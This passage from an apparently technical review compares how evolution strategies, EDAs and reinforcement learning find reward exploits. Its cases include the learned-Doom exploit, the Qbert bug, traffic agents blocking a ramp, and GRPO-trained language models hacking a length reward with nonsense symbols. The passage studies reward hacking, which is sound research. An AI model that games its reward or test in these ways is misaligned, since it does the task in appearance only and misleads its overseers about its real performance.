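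A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety. If an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and the search raises it to 1 percent, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than in the example with two draws and two outcomes. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, so a ten-thousandfold increase enters the average as only about 9.2. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, which gives about 100 here. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot planners that optimize learned rewards, cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that χ² penalties give guarantees that KL penalties can't.

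Limits on the search itself may control even less. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that capping edits to a language model's prompt doesn't directly limit how much the model's behaviour changes, and that a scoring shortcut in an optimized prompt can persist every time the prompt is used.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats the strength of optimization pressure as one source of failure, alongside the regions the policy can reach and the reliability of the reward. Showing that one search is more dangerous than another therefore requires measuring both KL per evaluation and damage per unit of KL. Suppose one search builds up KL ten times as fast as another. If the true score peaks at the same KL for both, the faster search passes the peak after a tenth as many evaluations. If the faster search's peak is at twenty times the KL, it passes its peak later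 than the slower search does. For CMA-ES and EDAs, KL per evaluation can be calculated in simple cases like the ones above, but nobody seems to have measured how the true score changes with KL when these methods optimize a flawed objective.

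## Exploits of simulators and learned scorers

Nobody seems to have made that measurement, but in a few published cases CMA-ES or a relative of it optimized a badly flawed score. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a game-playing agent inside a neural-network simulator, and the agent learned to stop the simulated monsters from firing. *Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021) kept the same search and varied the simulator. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) found a scoring bug in the Atari game Qbert with a much simpler evolution strategy. The molecule designs of Renz and colleagues also belong here, because one of their three optimizers works much like an EDA.

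| Case | Search | Size of a candidate | Budget | Blind search for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, one learned simulator | CMA-ES | 1,088 numbers | 64 candidates per generation, 16 plays each | None |
| Doom, changing simulator | CMA-ES | 1,088 numbers | 2,000 generations of the same size | None |
| Qbert | Evolution strategy with a round Gaussian of fixed size | 1.7 million numbers | 798 candidates per generation, 10 hours on 400 processors | None, but the search itself learned no linkage |
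| Molecules | Genetic algorithm, refitted network, particle swarm | One molecule | 10 runs of 151 rounds per optimizer | The genetic algorithm |

No published case seems to involve UMDA, BOA or another classic EDA. Such cases may have gone unreported, since 16 of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected had not been documented before.

### An agent trained in a learned copy of Doom

In the Doom level that Ha and Schmidhuber used, monsters on one side of a room throw fireballs and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The level counts as solved if the average score over 100 episodes (plays of the level) is above 750.

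Their agent has three networks. The vision network, with 4.4 million parameters, compresses each video frame to 64 numbers. The memory network, with 1.7 million, predicts the next frame's 64 numbers from the current ones, the agent's latest action and a stored summary of earlier frames. Its prediction is a probability distribution, so the same situation can lead to different futures. It also predicts whether the agent is about to die.

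The controller, which chooses the actions, has only 1,088 weights, one for each of the 64 numbers that describe the frame and the 1,024 numbers in the memory network's internal state. The weighted sum of these numbers determines whether the agent moves left, moves right or stays still.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in the real game and trained the vision and memory networks on the recordings. The memory network could then simulate the game by predicting a frame, receiving the controller's action, and predicting the next frame from both. CMA-ES searched for the controller's weights entirely inside this simulator, scoring each candidate by its average survival time over 16 episodes.

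In early experiments, this search produced a controller that moved the agent so that the monsters never fired during some episodes. If a fireball started to form, the agent's movements made the fireball disappear. Neither tactic works in the real game. The memory network had been trained only on random play, so its predictions could go badly wrong once a controller behaved differently. The controller could also read the memory network's whole internal state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internals of the game engine.

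To make the simulator harder to exploit, they raised its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them for 100 episodes in the real game. The figures are mean survival times with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
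| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not given | 210 ± 108 |

Both scores count time steps, so the proxy and true scores can be compared directly. At a temperature of 0.50 the controller almost always survives to the end in the simulator, but in the real game it does slightly worse than random play. At 1.15 it scores higher in the real game than in the simulator, because the simulator has become harder than the game.

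CMA-ES probably didn't have to search for the high score in the top row, although it looks like the worst exploit in the table. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the memory network never switches to a future in which a fireball forms. Almost any controller would get a nearly perfect score, so random search would find one on its first draw. At 0.50, it is unclear how much the controller contributed. Scoring a few hundred random controllers inside the simulator would have shown how common high scores were.

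CMA-ES also probably learned little about correlations between the weights. For 1,088 parameters, the covariance matrix has 592,416 free entries. A run of 2,000 generations, the length that Wellmer and Kwok used, evaluates 128,000 candidates over about 2 million episodes. At the default learning rates, that would replace only about 5 percent of the starting matrix. CMA-ES might still have learned one useful direction through its evolution path, but a search that varied all the weights equally and independently might have found the same controllers about as quickly.

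### A simulator that keeps changing

Raising the temperature adds randomness to the predictions of a single simulator. Wellmer and Kwok instead trained their controllers in a huge number of slightly different simulators, which they created using *dropout*, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. Developers normally use dropout only while training a network, to stop it from relying too heavily on any one unit. Wellmer and Kwok also left it on in the simulator while the controller practised, switching off a new random selection of units at every time step.

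They trained controllers for Doom and for a car-racing game, using CMA-ES with the same population and number of episodes as Ha and Schmidhuber. These are the average scores in the real games:

| Where the controller trained | Doom | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (random play) | 210 | −53 |
| One fixed simulator | 849 | 388 |
| Average of 10 dropout predictions | 798 | −53 |
| New dropout selection at every step | 933 | 610 |

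The changing simulator did best in both games, even though dropout training left the prediction error on recordings not used in training unchanged for Doom and increased it for car racing. Wellmer and Kwok suspect that the fixed simulator's errors were easier for the controller to exploit.

The best evidence for this comes from a version of the racing game with a simplified reward. The researchers trained the memory network with dropout. When they switched dropout off for the controller's practice, the controller scored −36 in the real game, about as badly as random play. It scored 625 when they left dropout on, even though dropout makes the network's predictions less accurate. A policy that depends on one particular error in the simulator is unlikely to keep working when the errors change at every step.

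Other ways of adding variety helped much less. The controller scored 399 with the plain fixed simulator, 455 with a little random noise added to the simulated frames, and 398 when episodes alternated between two separately trained simulators. These scores come from the real game, where a controller can do badly either because it learned an exploit or because the simulator was too poor to teach it to drive.

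The improvement on Doom is smaller than the one Ha and Schmidhuber got by adjusting the temperature, but Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce those temperature results. Their own fixed simulator gave a score of 849, close to the 868 that Ha and Schmidhuber reported at a temperature of 1.00. The high score of 1,092 at 1.15 may therefore be partly due to a lucky training run, since the standard deviations in the temperature table cover variation between episodes but not between runs.

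Neither paper shows that CMA-ES found exploits faster than blind search would have, because both changed the simulator and kept the optimizer the same. An experiment using fairly little compute could make this comparison by running the (1+1)-ES or a simple genetic algorithm in the same simulator, for the same number of episodes, and testing the resulting controllers in the real game at regular intervals.

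### The Qbert bug

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested how well a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s could play Atari games. Each candidate was a 1.7-million-weight neural network that read the screen and chose joystick movements. In every generation, the search added random noise to the current weights to make 798 candidates, scored each on one game, and moved to a weighted average of the best 50.

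They had planned to adapt the step size as well, but with so many weights and at most a few thousand generations, the step size hardly changed, so they left its adaptation out of their description of the algorithm. Only the mean of the search distribution moved, so the search learned nothing about which weights should change together.

This search found two odd ways to score in Qbert, a game in which the player hops between platforms while being chased by enemies. In one, the agent stops trying to finish the level and waits for an enemy to come close. Then it jumps off the edge, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, so it can repeat this indefinitely.

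The other is a bug in the game that the researchers couldn't explain. The agent finishes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. The platforms start to blink, the second level never begins, and the score climbs to nearly a million points before the time limit.

Even the network that had learned to exploit this bug couldn't trigger it reliably. Of 30 test games with slightly different starts, 22 ended with a low score. The best of the three Qbert runs averaged 263,242 points, about what eight games near a million points and 22 ordinary games would average. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

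Chrabaszcz and colleagues also did three runs of an evolution strategy developed at OpenAI, with the same budget, and the best run averaged 12,775 points. Like the older method, it samples from a round Gaussian of fixed size, so the difference in results isn't evidence about the effect of learning correlations. With only three runs of each, it could easily be chance that the older method found the bug once and OpenAI's didn't find it at all.

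The Qbert paper does not test random search. It would have been a worthwhile baseline, because simple random search beat carefully designed evolution strategies and reinforcement learning on some Atari games in work by Such and colleagues, which the paper mentions. The Qbert bug still matters for the comparison, because a search over 1.7 million parameters found this strange, high-scoring exploit without learning any linkage.

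### Molecules that please one classifier

Renz and colleagues, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, compared three optimizers that differ in whether they learn the structure of the search space. The first was a genetic algorithm, which does not learn linkage. The second used a neural network that writes molecules as strings of characters. In each round, the network generated molecules and then trained further on the best of them, which is the cycle of an EDA with a network in place of the probability model. The third was a particle swarm, in which many search points share information about where they have found high scores.

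The scorer was a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive against a drug target. A molecule's score was the share of trees that classified it as active. There was little training data. According to Langevin and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, one of the three datasets had 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, and the other two had 59 and 140 active molecules.

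The optimized score rose more than the control scores, which sometimes fell, but the classifiers already disagreed before any search began. On the dataset with 40 active molecules, even the best unoptimized molecules, with scores of 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the classifier trained on the other half of the data.

To find out how much of the gap this explained, Langevin and colleagues estimated the range of control scores that ordinary molecules with the same optimized scores would get. The control scores from the optimization runs stayed within or above that range. The researchers then built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start, and none of the three optimizers produced a major gap. But they had also taken the starting molecules from the same dataset as the classifiers' training data instead of a general chemical database, so either change could have helped keep the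 gap small.

The published results don't allow a ranking of the optimizers. Langevin and colleagues plot the results by round without giving numbers for each optimizer, and a round may involve a different number of evaluations for each one. The network had also learned from existing molecules before the search began, which may have given it a head start.

One hint of a difference comes from the two tasks where the classifiers agreed. Langevin and colleagues single out the network's molecules in those tasks as chemically implausible, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. Control scores can't detect such failures if all the classifiers make the same mistake. However, Langevin and colleagues were commenting on sample molecules and did not count the implausible ones for each optimizer.

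### Searching for failures on purpose

Engineers often test control systems by *falsification*, which means searching for inputs that make a system break a stated requirement. Suppose a car has to stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. A candidate is a sequence of throttle and brake settings, and an evaluation is one simulated drive. The drive's *robustness* is the margin by which it met the requirement, here 120 minus the car's highest speed in that time. The search tries to push this number below zero.

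The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification tools and also runs uniform random sampling, a baseline that most of the cases above lack. In the 2025 edition, each tool had ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers the following year's edition.

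Three of the adaptive tools are of particular interest:

- ForeSee uses CMA-ES to search for inputs. A separate tree search decides which part of the requirement to attack.
- ATheNA uses simulated annealing, which alters one candidate at random and sometimes accepts a worse copy. Engineers add hints about which inputs to try.
- FReaK fits a surrogate to the simulations so far and calculates which input should come closest to breaking the requirement. It then simulates that input on the original system and refits the surrogate.

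On seven requirements, ForeSee and random sampling had different success rates. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those runs.

| Requirement to break | Random | ATheNA | ForeSee | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 5 (406) | 10 (5) |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (8) | 10 (221) | 7 (136) | 10 (2) |
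| First gear holds for 2.5 seconds once engaged | 1 (923) | 4 (340) | 10 (15) | 10 (9) |
| Fourth gear holds for 2.5 seconds once engaged | 3 (932) | 0 | 10 (61) | 10 (2) |
| Gap between two cars reaches 15 at least once every 30 seconds | 10 (15) | 10 (127) | 2 (78) | 10 (3) |
| Within every 30 seconds, the gap starts a 5-second stretch at 8 or more | 0 | 1 (561) | 7 (477) | 10 (177) |
| All gaps in a line of five cars stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds | 7 (338) | 10 (146) | 10 (158) | 10 (111) |

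On ten other requirements, random sampling and ForeSee both succeeded in every run. ForeSee needed fewer simulations on average for five of them, and random sampling needed fewer for the other five. Over all 17 requirements, random sampling succeeded in 131 of 170 runs, ATheNA in 134, ForeSee in 151 and FReaK in all 170.

The average simulation counts in the table leave out failed runs, so they understate the largest differences. If every failed run used its full 1,500 simulations, random sampling used about 14,400 simulations to find its one violation of the first-gear requirement. ForeSee needed 15 per violation, which makes it about 960 times as efficient, compared with 60 times based on the table's averages. Random sampling was more efficient on the requirement that the gap between two cars reach 15, where it needed 15 simulations per violation and ForeSee needed about 6,100.

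Adaptive search thus helped most where violations were rare, and it could be much worse than random sampling where they were common. This fits the earlier examples with switches, in which learning helps only if blind search would take a long time. But it is unclear how much of ForeSee's advantage came from learned correlations.

Random sampling is a much weaker baseline than blind mutation because it can't keep partial progress. If a violation needed ten throttle and brake settings to fall in the best fifth of their ranges, only about one random draw in 10 million would produce it. Mutation could improve the settings one at a time, provided each improvement lowered the robustness.

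ForeSee also had little time to learn correlations, because its tree search ran CMA-ES for only ten generations at a time. With ten settings to choose and the default learning rates, CMA-ES would replace only about 30 percent of its starting covariance matrix in that time. Some of ForeSee's success may instead come from splitting requirements into parts. Standard robustness can combine signals with very different scales, such as engine speed in thousands and car speed in tens, and one signal can hide changes in the other. ForeSee avoids this by working on one part at a time.

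The engineers' hints make it harder to use ATheNA as the missing blind-mutation baseline. For both gear requirements in the table, the engineers gave the automatic score no weight, so simulated annealing followed only their guess about what the throttle and brake should do. It may have failed on fourth gear because that guess was bad.

The teams could also choose how to describe the input signals, such as the number of throttle settings or how the signal moves between them, so two tools working on the same requirement may have had different search spaces. That could explain some of the surprising results, including ForeSee's difficulty with a gap that random sampling closed in 15 simulations.

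FReaK has the strongest results, and it learned structure during the run. On the requirements for the car's transmission, it needed fewer than ten simulations on average. However, it learned how the system responds to inputs, not which inputs tend to do well together. Learning a surrogate also didn't guarantee success. ARIsTEO, which also searches a surrogate and checks the results on the original system, succeeded in 119 of the 170 runs, fewer than random sampling.

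### How far a violation resembles an exploit

Both kinds of search have to find inputs that make a system behave in a way its designers didn't want. These inputs may be rare or may need several parts to change together. The number of simulations needed to find the first violation corresponds to the number of evaluations needed to find the first exploit. A search that learned which throttle and brake settings belong together could plausibly use the same ability to find a flaw in a physics simulator.

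But a falsification tool starts with a precise description of the failure. Robustness measures the distance to that failure, ForeSee breaks the description into parts, and FReaK builds it into its calculations. An optimizer that finds an exploit by chance has only the score its designers gave it, which may not indicate that an exploit is near. The competition results therefore probably overstate how quickly the same tools would find flaws that nobody has described.

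Falsification also has no separate intended solution that competes with an exploit. Every drive that breaks the speed requirement is a success, and the search stops at the first one. The competition therefore can't show whether learning would make a search more likely to find an exploit before the intended solution.

In falsification, the scorer is usually sound, because the tools are looking for faults in the control system. An approximate scoring method, however, can produce false violations. The tool FalCAuN, for example, checks signals only at certain points in time and can miss what happens between them. Khandait and colleagues report that, for this reason, an independent check failed to confirm some of the violations FalCAuN found. These inputs broke the requirement under FalCAuN's approximation but not under the exact definition, so they are much closer to specification exploits than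 genuine violations are.

Tools that search a surrogate face the same problem that Ha and Schmidhuber had with their learned Doom level. These tools usually guard against it by running each promising input on the original system. If the original system does not show the violation that the surrogate predicted, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the surrogate and searches again. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest a similar cycle for harder games, in which the agent collects new recordings from the real game and the simulator trains on them. In their Doom experiment, the simulator trained only on recordings of random play, which did not include the real monsters' responses to controllers that had learned to stop the simulated monsters from firing.

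## Reinforcement learning compared with evolution strategies

In the Doom and Qbert experiments, the search varied a controller's weights. Reinforcement learning usually varies the actions of a single policy instead. Its search distribution covers sequences of actions, so it can learn linkage among the actions.

### A policy-gradient update

Suppose an agent turns two dials, one after the other, each either up or down. It gets a reward of 1 if it turns both the same way and 0 otherwise. Its policy has three probabilities: that it turns the first dial up, that it turns the second up after turning the first up, and that it turns the second up after turning the first down. Each probability has its own adjustable number θ and equals 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Every θ starts at 0, so every probability starts at one half.

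In a *policy-gradient* update, the agent first plays some episodes with its current policy. It then subtracts the average reward from each episode's reward to get that episode's *advantage*. For every action in the episode, it finds the change in θ that would make the action more likely and multiplies this change by the advantage. The sum of these pushes gives the update:

θ ← θ + η × Σ A ∇ log π(action | situation)

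Here π is the policy, A is the advantage and η is the learning rate. If each of the four possible episodes occurs once, the pushes are as follows.

| First dial, second dial | Advantage | Push on "first up" | Push on "second up after up" | Push on "second up after down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | |
| Up, down | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | |
| Down, up | −0.5 | +0.25 | | −0.25 |
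| Down, down | +0.5 | −0.25 | | −0.25 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With a learning rate of 2, the probability that the second dial matches the first rises from 50 to 73 percent. The first dial is still equally likely to go either way. The policy has learned only to match the dials, so "up, up" and "down, down" have both become more likely. If the agent couldn't see what the first dial had done, the updates to the second dial would cancel out and the agent would learn nothing, just as UMDA can't represent linkage with independent probabilities.

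The agent can reinforce only what it has tried. If an exploit gives no reward until every step is complete, the agent therefore has to find it by chance, as blind mutation does.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) applies this kind of update to language models. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO clips the update to discourage large changes in probability, and developers can add a penalty, with weight β, on KL divergence from the original model.

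### Noise in the weights

The evolution strategy in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* makes 30 copies of a language model and adds random Gaussian noise to the weights of each. Every copy answers the prompts by always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness comes from the noise in the weights. The update moves the original model towards the noise in the copies that scored above average and away from the noise in the rest.

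A policy gradient uses much more information per response than an evolution strategy, because it calculates how each weight affected the probability of each token. The evolution strategy gets one number per copy of the model. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) calculate how much of the evolution strategy's step lies along the gradient when the reward changes linearly with the weights. For 30 copies of a model with 4 billion weights, it is at most about 8 billionths of the step's expected squared length. The rest is noise, which does little harm to performance on the task if most directions don't affect the reward.

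The noise has the same variance in every direction throughout, so the search never learns which weights should change together. But pretraining has already linked tokens in the network, so a random change to one of a language model's weights can produce coordinated changes to many tokens. Similarly, one mutation to the network that encoded Cheney's soft robots could change a whole block of cells.

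*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) combines the two kinds of exploration. Each perturbed copy of the model generates one response, and an advantage-weighted update then trains a single model on those responses.

### Hacks that reinforcement learning has found

The CoastRunners boat that circled a lagoon scored more than it could have by finishing the course normally, even though it kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way along the track. Dharna and colleagues think that a different layout of targets, or a track with no lagoon, would probably have prevented the circling. Each target gave a reward as soon as the boat hit it, so the agent could probably learn the loop one piece at a time.

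Designers rewarded agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover and then damage them again. This meant giving up some immediate reward, which a policy gradient can learn to do because it credits an action with rewards that come later in the episode.

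Baker and colleagues trained two teams against each other at hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps.

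Later exploits used flaws in the physics. Hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Surfing, like a locked exploit, needs several actions in the right order. But the seekers had already learned to use ramps, so they may have had to find only the last few steps.

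Dharna and colleagues don't describe a blind search on any of these games, so these cases can't show whether reinforcement learning found the exploits sooner than a blind search would have, or by how much.

### Two robots that stayed off their feet

One pair of experiments comes closer to a comparison. The evolutionary algorithm MAP-Elites stores the best candidate for each type of behaviour and mutates them at random. Researchers used it to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk. One solution was to flip the robot upside down and move quickly without its feet touching the ground.

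Batra and colleagues later used PPGA, a reinforcement learning method that also searches for varied behaviour, on a simulated humanoid. They wanted gaits ranging from feet always on the ground to feet never on the ground, and assumed that a gait with no foot contact was impossible. Normally the simulator ends a trial when the humanoid's torso drops too low. When they removed that rule, the humanoid fell over at once and propelled itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Each foot spent almost no time on the ground.

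Dharna and colleagues take the pair as support for their view that both kinds of algorithm routinely find similar exploits. The pair shows that this sort of solution doesn't require a particular body or a particular way of generating candidates. But both methods were looking for unusual behaviour, so a gait without foot contact was valuable even if it was slow. Either method might have missed it in an ordinary search for fast gaits. The robots had different bodies, and the account gives no numbers of evaluations, so the pair can't show which method finds exploits faster. It is also debatable whether the humanoid's gait is an exploit, since Batra and colleagues were looking for gaits across the whole range of foot contact.

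### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made an early attempt to measure how reward hacking changes as reinforcement learning agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards weighted the right goals incorrectly, others measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road.

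They then trained policy networks of different sizes. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks typically earned a higher proxy reward. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those five it fell suddenly.

In one traffic task, the policy controlled some of the cars, including cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed as a proxy. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the people on the ramp never finished their commutes.

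Besides network size, training time and the precision of the policy's actions affected the true reward. With one of the Riverraid proxy rewards, the true reward did not drop as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, it rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulator, letting the policy control acceleration more finely lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly unchanged, so someone monitoring only the proxy would have missed the drop.

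Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward wouldn't have caught most of these failures either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases tested, even after training. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of their detectors did poorly on at least one task.

A larger network can represent more complicated links between situations and actions, much as BOA can represent dependencies that UMDA can't. The results fit the idea that a richer model reaches exploits that a simpler one misses. But the study trained every agent with reinforcement learning, and a larger network also gives any search more policies to find. Running blind mutation on the same large networks would have shown whether the richer model or the larger set of policies mattered. The networks were also tiny by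 today's standards. The trusted policy for the average-speed task had one hidden layer of four units.

### Rewarding short answers

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (ICML 2026) has the most direct comparison of reward hacking by an evolution strategy and by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of the right length got the full reward.

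The researchers trained on only two prompts, the sum 3 + 5 and the question of whether penguins can fly if all birds can. In each of 1,000 iterations, GRPO and the evolution strategy both generated 30 responses per prompt, so their budgets were equal. The researchers ran each setting four times and tested the resulting models on eight other short questions.

With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in a few nonsense symbols. Larger penalties prevented this. The evolution strategy never produced such a model, although it had no KL penalty. The table gives means and standard deviations for the settings that scored above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect reward.

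| Method | Reward | KL from the original model | Any runs with nonsense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | No |
| Evolution strategy, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | No |
| Evolution strategy, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | No |

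The averages leave out every run that hacked the reward, so the first two rows cover fewer than four runs each. The hacked runs had probably moved furthest from the original model, so leaving them out may explain why the average KL is lowest for GRPO without a penalty, even though a penalty should reduce it. The omission also weakens the paper's argument that the evolution strategy avoided hacking despite earning about as much reward as GRPO at low β, because the comparison includes only the GRPO runs that hadn't hacked.

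The evolution strategy's reward was also well below the maximum. A reward of 0 means missing the target length by 2,000 characters, so 0.919 means missing it by about 160 characters on average. The correct answers to the test questions have at most five characters, so a single nonsense symbol would have scored at least 0.998. With more training, the evolution strategy might have found that short output too.

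The sample is also small. The researchers did four runs at each of three noise levels, and none of the 12 runs showed hacking. If the true rate of hacking were 22 percent, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no hacking in 12 runs.

The evolution strategy probably did not produce this result simply because it was bad at optimization. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, it beat every reinforcement learning method in the study with the same number of evaluated responses. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 60.5 percent accuracy, compared with 43.8 percent for the best reinforcement learning method.

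### Does averaging disfavour isolated exploits?

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* attributes the difference partly to where the randomness enters. GRPO samples every token, so each token is another chance to produce something strange. If a nonsense symbol had a 0.1 percent probability at each position, 18 percent of 200-token responses would contain it, and a group of 30 responses would almost certainly include at least one that did. GRPO could then reinforce the symbol if those responses scored well. In evolution strategies, a perturbed copy of the model that always chooses its most likely token writes the symbol only if the noise has made it the most likely choice.

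The other part of the explanation is *smoothing*. As *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out, the evolution strategy optimizes

f_σ(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)], with ε drawn from N(0, I)

where f is the reward, θ stands for the model's weights and σ is the size of the noise. The strategy looks for weights whose noisy copies do well on average, so a solution that works only at one exact setting of the weights has little value to it.

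Suppose a model has one weight, and the search tests copies of the model with noise of standard deviation 1 added to that weight. Honest behaviour earns a reward of 10 over a wide range of weights. An exploit earns 100, but only within a window 0.1 wide, and weights just outside the window earn nothing. When the search is centred on the exploit, about 4 percent of the copies land in the window, so the average reward is 4 and the search would favour honest behaviour. If the window were 1 wide, 38 percent would land in it, raising the average to 38, and the search would favour the exploit. It would also favour the narrow exploit if the noise were a hundred times smaller.

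So smoothing protects against exploits that small changes to the weights would break, however noticeable or harmful they are. Sims's falling towers would probably survive small changes, and so might a language model that has learned to answer everything with one symbol.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* supports its explanation with a 2018 study by Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley, who optimized a network of about 167,000 parameters with an evolution strategy and with an estimate of the ordinary gradient. Perturbing the weights degraded the evolution strategy's networks less. This supports the first half of the argument, that averaging favours robust solutions, but it doesn't establish the second half, that exploits are less robust than honest solutions. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* nevertheless cites the study as evidence that evolution strategies are inherently less prone to reward hacking,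 though it acknowledges elsewhere that direct evidence for its smoothing hypothesis is still missing.

The Qbert bug is a partial counterexample, because smoothing didn't stop the search from reaching a fairly fragile exploit. That search also added round Gaussian noise of a fixed size to all the weights, and the final network could trigger the bug in only about a quarter of its games. But the search used only the ranking of its candidates, so it wasn't optimizing the average reward in the formula.

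Reinforcement learning can also get some of this effect without an evolution strategy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds small perturbations of the weights to reinforcement learning. In one summarization test, run with a single random seed, performance was best at a moderate regularization strength and fell when the regularization was too strong. If the method does mitigate reward hacking, robustness to changes in the weights may matter more than whether the optimizer is evolutionary.

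A small experiment could test the smoothing explanation. Researchers could take the GRPO models that answered in nonsense symbols, add the evolution strategy's noise to their weights and measure the reward again. If the reward stayed high, smoothing could not explain why the evolution strategy did not produce such models.

### Drift on unrelated tasks

In April 2026, Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies don't always leave the rest of a model's behaviour alone. The low KL divergence in the short-answer test is therefore not enough to show that they are safer in this way. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn (Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions) and measured how much each stage changed the model's answers on all four. Their GRPO runs had no KL penalty.

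On Countdown, the first task, the evolution strategy changed the model slightly less than GRPO, with a KL of 0.21 nats compared with 0.38. But its changes carried over more to tasks the model wasn't training on, where the average change was 53 percent of the change on the task in training, compared with 23 percent for GRPO. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 41 and 11 percentage points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

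The evolution strategy did worse than GRPO on one general test and better on another. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 percent with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

A rerun with a Llama model and one seed also gave mixed results. By the end, GRPO had moved further from the original model on chemistry, and the evolution strategy had moved further on the other three tasks, though only slightly further on the reading questions. The evolution strategy forgot more of the first task, Countdown. Its accuracy on that task dropped from 37.4 to 20.3 percent over the later stages, while GRPO's rose slightly.

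Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the reward, the evolution strategy's noise never cancels completely, and nothing pulls the weights back. The expected squared distance from the starting weights is

α²Td/N

for a learning rate α, T iterations, d weights and N copies. With the Qwen model's 4 billion weights, 30 copies and a learning rate of 0.00075, this predicts a distance of 87 after the first 100 iterations and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO's weights had moved only 1.0 and 1.8.

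This is a continuous version of the genetic drift that fixes irrelevant switches in an EDA. A weight with no effect on the training reward may still matter for another task, so the drift can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. But none of the four rewards was deliberately flawed, and Hoy and colleagues didn't test for reward hacking, which a search could avoid while still causing more side effects.

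Both studies rely on KL, which Gao and colleagues had already found unsuitable for comparing how much different algorithms optimize.

### Where the noise enters and what the search learns

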